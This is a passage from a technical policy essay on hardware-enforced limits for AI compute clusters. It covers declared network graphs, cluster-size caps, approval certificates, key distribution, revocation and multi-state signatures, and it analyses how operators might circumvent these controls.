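If A4 only needs to send B1 finished weights, the rule could permit only a single file with an approved hash. Petrie and Aarne's protocol also allows time or bandwidth limits on a connection. These would confine relaying to certain hours or slow it down, but they wouldn't prevent it.

Deleting the pair (A4, B1) would close the route, as long as the hardware is not compromised. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might compromise a small number of devices and use them as a bridge to carry averaged gradients (the proposed changes to the weights) between clusters meant to be separate. In the example, the attacker would need one device in each group. The compromised A device would read its group's average and pass it to the compromised B device, which would send it to the rest of B using its own valid key. The same attack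 would work on two groups of 1,000 accelerators, and the attacker would still have to break only two enclosures out of 2,000. An enclosure that is hard to defeat therefore gives less protection here than in a scheme where the attacker has to defeat every one.

### What a limit on cluster size has to count

One scheme that O'Gara and colleagues discuss sets an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may communicate with. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of the chips it exchanges data with. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can authorise a change to the cap. Chips check the cap periodically and reduce their connections if it has gone down.

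Limiting the number of neighbours each device may have does not limit the size of the cluster. In the example, no device has more than four neighbours, but all eight are connected, directly or through other devices. Even a limit of two neighbours would let an operator connect 1,000 accelerators, or any larger number, in a ring. Engineers already use rings to average gradients. Each accelerator passes partial sums to the next until every accelerator has the total.

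The cap therefore has to apply to connected groups, and which groups to count depends on what the limit is for.

Joint training needs data to flow both ways. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains that sites training a model together exchange gradients so that they can all make the same update. If group A can send to group B but not receive from it, B can use A's first gradient, but A never receives B's. After one update, the two groups hold different weights. A's later gradients are computed for A's weights, so they become less and less useful for updating B's.

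The relevant number for a limit on joint training is therefore the size of the largest two-way group, or strongly connected component, in which data from any device can reach any other. In the example, this group has four devices. Adding the pair (B1, A4) would increase the graph from 25 pairs to 26 and the largest two-way group to eight devices. The new pair would not count towards a cap on neighbours, because A4 and B1 were already neighbours.

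A limit on the total computation behind a model needs a different count, because one-way links can contribute to that total. Group A could train a model for a month and send the weights to group B to train further, or it could generate text for B to train on. Either way, B's model would draw on work by all eight accelerators. The rule should therefore count, for each device, the devices whose data can reach it, including itself. That count is four for each device in A and eight for each device in B.

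Ignoring the direction of the arrows and counting every device with any connection to the rest can greatly exaggerate the size of a cluster, although it is simpler. Suppose a storage server sends the same training data to 100 separate groups of eight accelerators. The groups cannot exchange anything with one another, but this method would count them and the server as one cluster of 801 devices.

| Graph | Most neighbours of any device | Largest two-way group | Most devices whose data can reach one device | Largest group, ignoring direction |
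|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight-device example | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| The same, with B1 to A4 added | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A two-way ring of 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A server sending to 100 groups of 8 | 800 | 8 | 9 | 801 |

Strictly one-way links are hard to build, which is a reason for caution about the two-way count. Most networks acknowledge the data they deliver. With UALink, one accelerator can read another's memory, so the request and the data travel in opposite directions. The arrow in the graph should follow the data, but the interlock would still have to let the request or the acknowledgement through. It would need to keep these messages short and in a fixed format, or an operator could use them to slowly send data backwards.

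A cluster could also get around the cap by changing its graph between jobs. A4 could train with group A on Monday and join a job with group B on Tuesday, still holding Monday's weights in its memory. Each day's graph would satisfy a cap of five, though the two together connect all eight devices. The guarantee processor could wipe the accelerator's memory between jobs, but copies saved on the storage network would still let the weights pass between groups. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns more broadly that circumvention may be difficult to detect unless somebody can link and audit the use of computing power over time and across disconnected clusters.

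### The fixed set

RAND's fixed set, a predetermined group of accelerators, is a less flexible way to control the same connections. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the builder assembles the group into a pod with a severely limited connection to the outside. The chips check for unauthorised changes, such as modified firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any.

As a graph, a fixed set is a group of accelerators in which every pair may communicate, plus a very slow connection to everything else. Its membership doesn't change between jobs, so nobody has to draw up or approve a graph for each one, which makes it simpler than encrypted cluster formation. It is also more wasteful, because an operator with eight pods of 128 accelerators could never run a job on 200, even if the law allowed jobs of 500. With a declared graph, the same 1,024 accelerators could form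 any groups the rule allows, and different groups the next day.

Replacing broken hardware is harder too. O'Gara and colleagues think failures may be a particular challenge for the fixed set, and they leave open whether anyone can securely change which chips belong to a pod. A declared graph can include spare devices from the start. If the limit were 1,000 accelerators, an operator might run 980 and declare 20 spares, which would also count towards the limit. Once the spares ran out, the operator would have to declare a new graph and repeat the setup.

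*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines the slow outside connection in most detail. Its example is a pod of 128 chips whose outside connection has enough bandwidth for the text going in and out of a finished model but not for training gradients. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, together with physical access and monitoring, and that inspectors would not have to see any code. Ansari also considers limits in the infrastructure around the chips feasible in the near term, but calls restrictions built into the chips speculative. He notes that NVLink already provides the fast connections inside a pod, but that nobody has yet built the enforced restriction on the outside connection.

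Text takes far less data to send than gradients. An outside connection carrying one megabit per second could send about 31,000 tokens per second at four bytes per token, enough to serve many users at once. Over the same connection, one full set of gradients for the 405 billion weights of Llama 3, at two bytes each, would take 75 days.

A declared graph also needs some version of this slow connection, because a cluster that answers requests from the internet has to exchange data with the outside world. If every such exchange counted as a link, any two clusters with internet access would belong to the same two-way group, and a cap on group size would be useless. A workable rule has to exempt some slow links from the count and limit their speed. The right limit depends on the minimum communication a joint training run needs.

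### Training over slow links

That amount has been falling. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, several groups of accelerators each train their own copy of a model for many steps before combining their changes. The copies diverge slightly during those steps, and combining the changes brings them back together.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of DiLoCo that needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data-parallel training, in which every group shares its changes at every step. The model is divided into 24 fragments. At each step a group sends one fragment and receives one, so each fragment is updated every 24 steps. The groups keep training while the fragments travel. In a separate test on a model with 2 billion parameters, shortening each number from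 16 bits to 4 before averaging gave comparable results, but shortening to 2 bits or 1 did unacceptable damage. Sending one fragment at a time would cut bandwidth by a factor of 24 and 4-bit numbers would cut it by another factor of four, for a total of 96, which is in line with the claimed hundredfold saving.

The resulting models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. After a trillion tokens, a model with 5 billion parameters trained in eight groups averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 with conventional training. On benchmarks with images, the scores were 58.8 and 58.7. Results were similar for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

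The method may not work as well at the scale of Llama 3, which is 45 times larger than the largest of these models. If it did, one fragment would contain about 17 billion weights and take up 8.4 gigabytes at 4 bits each. With a training step every ten seconds, each group would have to send just under 7 gigabits per second, compared with about 650 for ordinary data-parallel training. Each GPU in a GB200 NVL72 has a 400-gigabit network card, and one such card could carry the reduced traffic using less than 2 per cent of its capacity.

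A cap on outside bandwidth would therefore have to be very tight to prevent the joint run. On these figures, the run could go ahead under a cap of 10 gigabits per second for a whole pod, even though that is far below the 400 gigabits per second for each GPU. A cap of one megabit per second would prevent it, because a single fragment would take about 19 hours to send. That cap would be less effective against smaller models, because a fragment of the 9-billion-parameter model would take only 25 minutes to send and developers could train for longer between exchanges.

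Developers have commercial reasons to keep improving these methods, because no single site may have enough electricity for the largest runs. Epoch AI reports that Google split training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and that NVIDIA tested the approach on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. A ban on large runs would add another motive. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state cheating on such a ban would spread the work over many sites, and that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres, since several with perhaps 5,000 chips each could do a large run together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concludes that the effectiveness of fixed sets "may rapidly diminish" and recommends them only alongside measures that track or limit total computation. O'Gara and colleagues expect cluster limits to be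 among the mechanisms most weakened, and chip licensing and location verification to be less affected.

Training that works over slow links weakens a declared graph only where a rule exempts links for being slow or does not cover a network at all. If the graph leaves out a pair of devices, the receiver gets no key and cannot read the sender's data at any speed. A design that encrypted NVLink and InfiniBand but ignored the storage network would have controlled joint training quite well when training needed fast links, but would control it much less well now.

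The new methods also change the shape of the network. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the groups of accelerators normally do not communicate directly with one another. Each group exchanges fragments with a synchroniser, a program that combines the groups' changes and runs entirely on ordinary processors. (A group that has been out of action for a long time may copy the current state directly from another group.) If each group counts as one device, it has one neighbour, however many groups are training the model. A graph that listed only accelerators would show eight separate clusters, so it has to include the synchroniser's processors to show that the clusters form a single two-way group.

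Other methods have no central point. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces synchronisation among all workers with a step that does not involve the whole cluster at once and only keeps the disagreement between workers low. Its training results ranged from comparable with DiLoCo's to closely matching them. A rule based on finding a single moment when all workers exchange data would miss such a run, but the chain of connections between the workers would still appear in the graph.

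### Switches that compute

An ordinary switch can stay out of the graph because it forwards encrypted data without being able to read it. Some switches also do arithmetic on the data they receive. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* lists the Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP) as a feature of the SuperPOD's InfiniBand network. With SHARP, accelerators send their gradients to a switch, which adds them up and returns the total. In a large cluster, the switches form a tree, and each one passes its partial sum to the switch above.

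The switch has to decrypt the gradients before adding them, because adding two AES-GCM ciphertexts produces nonsense. Petrie and Aarne propose making the switch a device in the scheme, as with the UALink 2.0 switches. It then needs its own keys, a device ID, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure, because anyone who broke into it could read the gradients of every accelerator below it. The same applies to each switch in the tree.

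Suppose a switch called S adds up the gradients for group A. A1 to A4 each send to S and receive from it, which takes 8 pairs instead of the 12 that connected them directly. If S also does this for group B, the graph has 16 pairs. None of them joins an A device to a B device, but S can read data from both groups and send to both, so all eight accelerators now belong to one two-way group. An ordinary switch could serve both groups without connecting them, because it could not read the traffic from either.

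To keep the groups apart, the operator could give S two IDs with separate keys, one for each group, and rely on S's guarantee processor to stop data crossing between them. A4 needed a similar limit on forwarding in the earlier example, but the limit should be easier to enforce on a switch that performs a few fixed operations than on an accelerator that can run any program.

A rule must also define which devices count towards a limit. A cap of 1,000 accelerators should presumably not count switches, storage servers or synchronisers, but applying it requires tracing the paths through them. Each entry in V therefore needs a type as well as an ID, and an attacker must not be able to register an accelerator as a switch.

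An operator who did not want to protect the switches could turn SHARP off and have the accelerators add the gradients themselves, but this would use more bandwidth. When n accelerators average their gradients around a ring, each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the full set. With four accelerators, that is 1.5 times as much as each would send to a switch, and with 1,000 it is almost exactly twice as much.

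## Getting approval and the other devices' public keys

Once a guarantee processor has its list of receivers, it needs each receiver's public key and, if the rules require it, permission to send. The public keys must be genuine because the sender will use them to encrypt its session key. If an operator could replace B1's public key with one whose private key is on a laptop, the laptop would receive the session key and could read everything the sender transmits to its group.

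### Asking an authority or checking a table

Petrie and Aarne give two options for this step. In the first, the guarantee processor sends its list of receivers to an outside governance system and requests permission to send data to them, possibly with a limit on time or bandwidth. The system returns an approval certificate and the receivers' public keys. In the second, the guarantee processor looks up the keys in a table stored on the device, without contacting an outside system.

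In the eight-device example, A4 would request approval to send to A1, A2, A3 and B1. B1 could later check the resulting certificate before loading A4's session key. The protocol makes this check optional, but it is worth having. If an attacker compromised A4's guarantee processor and used it to send a session key to B2, B2 could reject the key only if it checked for approval.

| | Outside approval | Local table |
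|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The authority learns of each cluster before it starts and can refuse it | The authority learns only what the owner reports |
| Secrecy | The authority receives device IDs and permitted pairs | The graph stays on site |
| Work without an outside connection | Possible if somebody carries requests and certificates in and out | Possible until the table needs an update |
| Outages | Approved clusters run until their certificates expire, but new ones cannot start | No immediate effect |
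| Central power | Whoever signs certificates can stop a cluster by refusing | Whoever supplies the table decides which devices count as genuine |

With a local table, the guarantee processor's firmware could still limit cluster size by rejecting any graph whose largest two-way group exceeds 1,000 accelerators. But a firmware rule applies to every owner alike and can use only information available on the device, whereas an authority could also refuse approval to a developer that had failed a safety audit.

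Petrie and Aarne see two advantages in outside approval. States could require every cluster to report its configuration before starting work, and a central service would reduce the amount of public-key cryptography. They don't explain how the service would do this, but part of the reduction probably comes from checking fewer signatures. If 16,000 devices each checked a separate certificate for every other device, they would make about 256 million checks, compared with 16,000 if one certificate covered all the keys. A signed local table would need just as few checks.

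A guarantee processor could also take the keys from a local table and ask the authority only for approval, which would let it reveal less about the cluster.

### How a public key comes to be trusted

Anyone can generate a public key, so before trusting one, other devices need evidence that the matching private key is inside a genuine device with an intact secure enclosure and a guarantee processor that follows the rules.

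The evidence has to start at the factory, where each guarantee processor would ideally generate its own key pair and release only the public key, so that not even the manufacturer had a copy of the private key. The manufacturer would then record the public key with a unique device ID.

The ID has to be hard to change. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes "offline licensing", in which a chip stops working unless its owner regularly loads a new licence from a regulator. He warns that if owners could alter the IDs, they could run thousands of chips on one licence. In a cluster, copying the private key as well would be worse, because two devices could then share the identity of B1 and appear in the graph as one device.

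The manufacturer can vouch for a device through a chain of certificates. It keeps a root key in a secure place and uses it to sign certificates for a few intermediate keys, perhaps one per factory. It then uses the intermediate keys to sign certificates for individual devices. When B1 presents its certificate, A4 checks the signatures back to the root, so the root's public key is the only one A4 has to store in advance. This works even if the manufacturer made B1 years after A4. But anyone who controls an intermediate key can also certify a program on a laptop as if it were a device.

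A table is a closed list, so a made-up device is useless until somebody adds it to the table. Petrie and Aarne expect the manufacturer to supply the table in most cases, and note that NVIDIA already supports local attestation checks for machines with no outside connection. With 8-byte IDs and the 32-byte public keys common in elliptic-curve cryptography, a table of a million devices would fit in 40 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne would prefer algorithms that quantum computers cannot break, which need longer keys. With ML-KEM-768, a US standard whose public keys take 1,184 bytes, the same table would take about 1.2 gigabytes, but each cluster would need only its own part.

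Both methods rely on the manufacturer's honesty. For agreements between states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory should publish its own table, so that third parties can compare them. If inspectors from three states each record 10,000 devices and the manufacturer's table contains 10,001, the extra entry needs an explanation. An ID that appears with different keys in different tables also needs one.

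Guarantee processors would also need a rule for when the three states' tables disagree. If they accepted only devices listed in all three tables, any one state could exclude a device by leaving it out. If two tables were enough, two states together could get a fake device accepted.

Matching tables are good evidence only if each party recorded the keys independently. If the inspectors copied the manufacturer's list, they also copied any false entries. The tables would still match if someone at the factory kept the private keys, or if a thief later extracted one from a broken enclosure.

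The guarantee processor also needs the authority's public key to check approval certificates. Petrie's 2024 design puts this key in the chip's firmware, which the manufacturer signs. The manufacturer can therefore replace the key if someone steals the matching private key, but it could also substitute a key of its own.

The later design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) hardwires the key instead. It puts thousands of small circuits on each chip, and each circuit disables part of the chip if there is no current licence. Nobody can replace a hardwired key, even after a theft, so Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips.

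### What an approval certificate has to contain

Petrie and Aarne do not specify a format for the approval certificate. The closest published model is the licence in Petrie's 2024 paper, which contains a chip's ID, the number of clock cycles it may run, a licence ID and the regulator's signature. The chip checks that the chip ID matches its own, the licence ID is higher than any it has used before, the number of cycles is reasonable and the signature is valid.

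An approval certificate needs more fields because it covers connections among many devices. The format below is inferred from the protocol and Petrie's licence.

| Field | What it contains | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The authority, and which of its keys it used | A body entitled to approve small clusters could approve large ones |
| Graph hash | A fingerprint of the declared network graph | The operator could add pairs after approval |
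| Device IDs and keys | Each device's ID with its public key | The operator could substitute a key it controls |
| Limits | Any caps on bandwidth or hours of use | Permission for an occasional transfer would allow constant traffic |
| Validity period | Start and end dates | The authority could never withdraw approval |
| Serial number | A number that rises with each new certificate | The operator could return to an older, looser approval |
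| Signature | The authority's signature over all the other fields | Anyone could write or alter a certificate |

The graph hash has to cover the pairs as well as the devices. In the eight-device example, adding the pair (B1, A4) merges the two groups without changing the list of devices. A certificate that listed only the devices would be valid for both graphs.

The serial number has to work differently from Petrie's licence ID. His chip never accepts the same licence twice, because each licence allows a fixed amount of work. But a cluster has to reuse its certificate after every restart, so the guarantee processor should refuse a certificate only if its serial number is lower than the highest it has already accepted.

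Suppose certificate 41 approves the graph with the extra pair and certificate 42 approves the graph without it. A device that has loaded 42 will no longer accept 41. An operator who prefers 41 could keep using it by not loading 42, but only until 41 expires. An operator who regularly switched between two approved graphs would need one certificate containing the hashes of both graphs.

Petrie also describes a way to prevent reuse that requires no record of past licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a random number, which the regulator includes in the licence it signs. An old licence contains the wrong number, so the chip rejects it. In a cluster, the operator would need new approval after every restart, which could be a serious burden for a job interrupted as often as Meta's Llama 3 run. Serial numbers avoid this. If the graph already includes spare devices, replacing a broken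 accelerator with one of them doesn't require a new certificate either.

### Expiry and revocation

An authority may want to withdraw approval before a certificate expires, for example because a device has gone missing. Web browsers handle a similar problem by checking lists of revoked certificates. This works because the person using the browser wants to know if a certificate has been revoked. An accelerator's owner may not want its devices to receive such a list, and can cut the connection that would deliver it.

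Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to switch off a device remotely is to stop renewing its permission, since the owner could block any "stop" signal. Revocation therefore takes effect only when the current certificate expires. If an authority decides at a random moment to revoke a 90-day certificate, the cluster can keep running for 45 more days on average, and for 90 at most.

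Shortening the period makes revocation faster but outages more dangerous. A seven-day certificate expires within a week of the authority's decision to stop the cluster, but it also expires if the authority's service fails for a week. Petrie recommends that licences for his off-switch last for days, long enough to restore contact by satellite or by carrying storage devices to the site. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG report, suggests a one-month period for firmware at first, while engineers are still finding bugs, and gives three months as an example for later versions. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner whose licence lasts three months can ignore a new rule for that long.

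Petrie's 2024 licence measures its period in clock cycles, so it doesn't need a trustworthy clock. His example allows 10^15 cycles, or about 6.4 days of continuous use at 1.8 billion cycles a second. But an owner could save up cycles by leaving the chip idle, or collect licences and use them after the regulator stopped issuing more. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie proposes requiring an attestation that the chip has used its old licences before it gets new ones. An approval certificate with an end date does not have this problem, as long as the owner cannot turn back the guarantee processor's clock.

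Existing chips may also have too little secure memory for frequent renewals. Petrie would record used licences in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can burn but never restore, and thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with 6.4-day licences. Making them last five years would require 18-day licences, which would slow revocation. A new chip could include more of this memory. In one variant of Petrie's 2025 design, each circuit has 2,000 one-time bits, enough for daily licences over five years.

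None of this requires a permanent outside connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could collect the device IDs, email them to the regulator from another computer and carry the licences back. Petrie and Aarne also suggest data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, so frequent renewals could come in with no risk of secrets leaving by the same route. This works for renewals of an unchanged graph, but a request to approve a new graph has to go out another way.

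Local tables become outdated too. If a thief extracts a listed device's private key, every cluster with the old table will still accept that key. The table therefore needs an expiry date and a version number, and the guarantee processor must reject earlier versions. But expiry makes the second option somewhat less independent, because each cluster then depends on whoever publishes the next table.

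The protocol does not specify what happens when a certificate expires during a job. The session keys are already in the encryption circuits and would keep working, so expiry would have no effect unless the guarantee processor erased them. Removing a single device requires new session keys for the others, because the removed device still has the old ones.

### Requiring several signatures

If a single authority approves clusters with a single key, a thief who copies the key can approve any cluster. If someone destroys every copy, nobody can approve anything.

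Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring signatures from at least k of n named parties. They give code for checking a firmware update this way, and the same procedure would work for an approval certificate. The guarantee processor discards invalid signatures, signatures from parties not on its list, and additional signatures from a party it has already counted. It accepts the certificate if at least k signatures remain.

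Suppose five states, P, Q, R, S and T, are on the list, and k is three. A certificate arrives with two signatures from P, one from Q and one from a state that isn't on the list. Only P and Q count, so the guarantee processor rejects it. If R signs too, the certificate passes, even if S and T object.

| Signatures required, out of five | Refusals that block approval | Keys a thief must steal | Lost keys the system can survive |
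|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

In general, blocking a certificate takes n − k + 1 refusals. (*International Security Applications* gives n − k, which is one too few. If two of the five states refuse, the other three can still approve.)

If one signature is enough (k = 1), no foreign state can shut down a cluster that its own government supports, but every government can also approve its own developers, so the system cannot enforce a limit the states have agreed on. If all five must sign (k = 5), each state can veto any cluster in the world.

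*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes requiring all the approving states to sign any new firmware version that changes the rules, but letting a smaller share, such as a majority, extend the current version. This prevents a single state from letting everyone's firmware expire. Expiry would be most dangerous if that state had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because it could then disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

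Letting one state extend the current version alone would be risky, because it could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones and using them in some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approving states, two could threaten to withhold an extension unless the third met their demands.

Approval certificates could work similarly, with three signatures required for a new graph and two to renew an unchanged one. An approved cluster would then lose its permission only if at least four of the five states refused to renew it. That would reassure the owner but make the cluster harder to stop if it later turned out to be dangerous.

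### The objection that approval is an off switch

Buyers may not want hardware that needs another country's permission to keep working. A dispute over NVIDIA's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls, shows how sensitive the issue is.

On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator said American AI experts had disclosed that NVIDIA's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were mature (China Daily, 2025). NVIDIA told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). In a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA also argued that its GPUs should not have such controls. As a warning, it cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s for which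 the government would have held copies of the keys (CPO Magazine, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*).

Americans had made proposals of this kind, but that is not evidence that the H20 contained anything similar. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms in advanced AI chips before export. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these might include regular location checks through a server. CNAS (2024), a report from an American think tank, had suggested firmware that would tie a chip's operating licence to the terms of its export licence. Petrie wrote his 2024 paper partly to help enforce American export controls.

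American policy can also change quickly. In January 2026, the US government stopped presuming it would refuse exports of the more powerful H200 to China and began considering them case by case, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes. A Chinese company whose chips needed regular American approval would be exposed to the next change even after paying for them.

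An approval certificate is less drastic than a switch that turns off the whole chip, because each accelerator can still work alone after the certificate expires. That would be of little use to a developer whose jobs need thousands of accelerators working together. Petrie and colleagues describe a licence requirement for general use of a device as "effectively a remote off-switch".

NVIDIA's post objects to controls that can disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent". One reply is that the flexHEG proposal would publish the guarantee processor's design and let every party inspect samples. Buyers would then know what they were accepting, but they would still depend on whoever signed the certificates.

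Another reply is to divide the power among several major states. *International Security Applications* suggests that a device accept an operating licence from any one of them, so that it would stop working only if they all refused. If China were one of those states, the United States could not disable Chinese clusters by itself, but China could also approve any cluster it liked. The arrangement could therefore work against a terrorist group that every state would refuse, but it could not hold China or the United States to a treaty limit.

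The third reply is a baseline ruleset, a minimal set of rules that owners could always fall back on. After a licence expired, devices could still form small clusters with a slow outside connection, or run particular models that an authority had permanently approved as safe. A business that used an approved model could keep working. The guarantee processors would need a local table to find one another's keys without the authority's help.

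Petrie and Aarne warn that a baseline would weaken governance if set too high and protect almost nobody if set too low. Nobody could fix a security flaw in it without the owners' cooperation. It would also do little for developers of the largest models, and *International Security Applications* expects major states to reject any arrangement that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely.

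States could also give up the power to refuse approval and use the hardware only to verify what owners had done. That would remove the off switch from the protocol, but also states' ability to stop a forbidden cluster before it starts.

These replies help states that have a signature more than those that don't. *International Security Applications* suggests that smaller states could share one signature as a bloc, but any single member could still be outvoted. Inspectors could examine the guarantee processor in detail, but a hidden off switch could be in the accelerator itself, whose design the manufacturer keeps secret. For that reason, even a fully trustworthy guarantee processor could not have settled the argument over the H20.

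### The objection that requests reveal cluster plans

A request for approval can reveal a lot even if it includes no model weights or training data. The number of device IDs shows how large the job is, and the date shows roughly when it will start. The pairs may suggest how the developer has split up its model. In the eight-device example, the single link from A4 to B1 might suggest that one group trains a model and the other runs it. If three of five states must approve each request, at least two foreign governments would receive this information about each cluster.

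Petrie and Aarne generally propose to address secrecy concerns by checking rules on the device and reporting only the result. They don't apply this to approval requests in detail, but the protocol's parts would allow it. The guarantee processors could take their keys from a local table and check that the graph's largest two-way group was within the limit. They would then send the authority the graph's hash and a signed statement that the graph had passed. The authority would sign the hash without receiving the graph, and the certificate would no longer list device IDs and keys.

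The hash would have to include a secret random number. Otherwise, an authority that knew a company's device IDs could hash some likely graphs and look for a match. Even with this number, the authority would learn who was asking and when, and it would have to trust the guarantee processors' check.

States may also worry that others have secretly issued approvals, such as a certificate for an undeclared cluster. A government can prove that it issued a certificate by showing the signature, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving it did not issue one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its private key. *International Security Applications* suggests keeping each approving state's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs. A missing number would then point to a hidden approval, provided no copy of the key existed elsewhere.

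## Creating and exchanging session keys

After step 3, a guarantee processor has its list of approved receivers and a public key for each. In steps 4 to 7, it makes the key that will encrypt its accelerator's traffic and gives copies only to those receivers.

### How a key gets from sender to receiver

In the eight-device example, A4 may send to A1, A2, A3 and B1. In step 4, its guarantee processor generates a random session key for AES-GCM and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many for an attacker to try. But if a bug left the random number generator with only a million possible starting points, an attacker could try every resulting key in moments.

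Loading the key is also risky if the guarantee processor and the encryption circuit are separate chips, because an attacker could probe the connection between them. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, report this weakness in a prototype that Microsoft and the chipmaker Graphcore built. A separate chip on the board handled key exchange, much as a guarantee processor would, and circuits on the accelerator encrypted its traffic with the host computer. The additions took up less than 1 per cent of the accelerator chip, but the prototype did not encrypt links between accelerators. To protect the connection between the two chips, Vaswani and colleagues suggest moving the key-handling circuits onto the accelerator's die in later generations. A retrofitted design would instead need a secure enclosure around both chips.

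In step 5, A4's guarantee processor encrypts the session key four times, once with each receiver's public key, and sends out the encrypted copies. In steps 6 and 7, each receiver decrypts its copy, may check that A4 has approval to send to it, and loads the key for decrypting incoming data. A4 also receives session keys from A1, A2 and A3, but not from B1, which is not permitted to send to it. The whole example needs 8 session keys and 25 encrypted deliveries, with one delivery for each permitted pair of sender and receiver.

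The published steps don't require receivers to confirm that they have loaded the key. If A4 starts sending as soon as it has loaded its own copy, some data will arrive before the receivers can decrypt it. A working version would presumably make A4 wait for confirmation from every receiver.

### One key per sender or one per pair

In this protocol, A4 uses a single key, called a sender key, for everything it sends. A4 could instead use a separate key for each of its four receivers.

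Petrie and Aarne chose sender keys because accelerators often send the same data to many others. A4 can encrypt an averaged gradient once, and an ordinary switch can copy the ciphertext to A1, A2 and A3. With pairwise keys, A4 would have to encrypt the gradient three times and send three different ciphertexts, which is a lot of extra work at hundreds of gigabytes per second.

Sender keys don't reduce the number of deliveries, however, because every receiver needs its own encrypted copy. The table counts one pairwise key for each direction of a link.

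| Cluster | Sender keys | Pairwise keys | Deliveries with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight-device example | 8 | 25 | 25 |
| 72 devices, all sending to all | 72 | 5,112 | 5,112 |
| 1,024 devices, all sending to all | 1,024 | 1,047,552 | 1,047,552 |

The total number of key encryptions and decryptions grows roughly with the square of the cluster's size, but the devices share the work. In a cluster of 1,024, each guarantee processor encrypts its key 1,023 times and decrypts 1,023 keys from others. If each operation took a millisecond, the exchange would take about two seconds. For the 16,000 GPUs that trained Llama 3, it would take about 32 seconds. These are worst-case figures, since few jobs need every accelerator to send directly to every other.

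### What a shared key gives away

B1 holds A4's sender key so it can receive updated weights. The same key decrypts everything A4 sends to A1, A2 and A3, including gradients from training. B1 would not normally receive those messages, but the owner controls the cables and switches and could route copies to it. An intact interlock at B1 could reject messages addressed to other devices, so the main danger is a compromised B1.

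A compromised B1 could also get around limits on its own link. If the approval certificate allows A4 to send B1 only one megabit per second, B1 could instead read copies of A4's traffic to A1 at full speed.

Forgery is a bigger problem for the graph. AES-GCM detects changes made by anyone who lacks the key, but B1 has A4's key. B1 can therefore encrypt a message with that key and send it to A1, which will accept it as A4's. The declared graph allows none of the 16 pairs from B to A, yet one compromised device in B can now send data to three devices in A. With the permitted link from A4, this joins the two groups of four into one group of eight with traffic in both directions, and the attacker doesn't need to tamper with any device in group A.

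Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that someone who compromises a device could use its keys to read or fake transmissions. The damage depends on how many senders the device listens to. In a cluster of 1,024 devices where each sends to all the others, every device holds every sender key, so one break-in exposes all 1,047,552 links. With pairwise keys, the same break-in would expose only the 2,046 links to and from that device, about 0.2 per cent of the total.

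### Separate keys and periodic signatures

A compromise between the two methods is to give each group of receivers its own key. A4 could use one key for A1, A2 and A3 and another for B1. The example would then need 9 session keys instead of 8, but still 25 deliveries. B1 could no longer read A4's training traffic or forge messages to group A. A4's encryption circuit would have to choose the key by destination and encrypt data twice if it was meant for both groups.

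Devices should share a key only if they are all allowed to read the same data and send to one another. A1, A2 and A3 meet both conditions. A2 could still forge a message from A4 to A1, but this would not open a forbidden route, because A2 is already allowed to send to A1. However, the forgery would let a compromised A2 put false entries in A4's computation records.

Periodic signatures can expose this kind of forgery. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of the hashes of the messages it has already sent. A2 holds A4's session key but not A4's private key, so it cannot produce this signature. If A1 has accepted a forged message, the messages it attributes to A4 will not match the hash A4 signed.

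Lost packets would also cause mismatches, and Petrie and Aarne note that the scheme has to handle them sensibly. One way would be for A4 to number its packets and sign a list of their hashes. A1 would then check only that every packet it accepted was on the list, because an unlisted packet would mean a forgery, whereas a listed packet that A1 never received would mean a loss in the network.

This detects forgeries only after the receiver has accepted the data. With one signature per second on a link of 50 gigabytes per second, A1 could accept up to 50 gigabytes of forged data before the next check. More frequent signatures shorten the delay but give the guarantee processor more work. Signatures also don't stop B1 from reading the traffic, so a cluster that needs secrecy between groups still needs separate keys.

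### The missing signature

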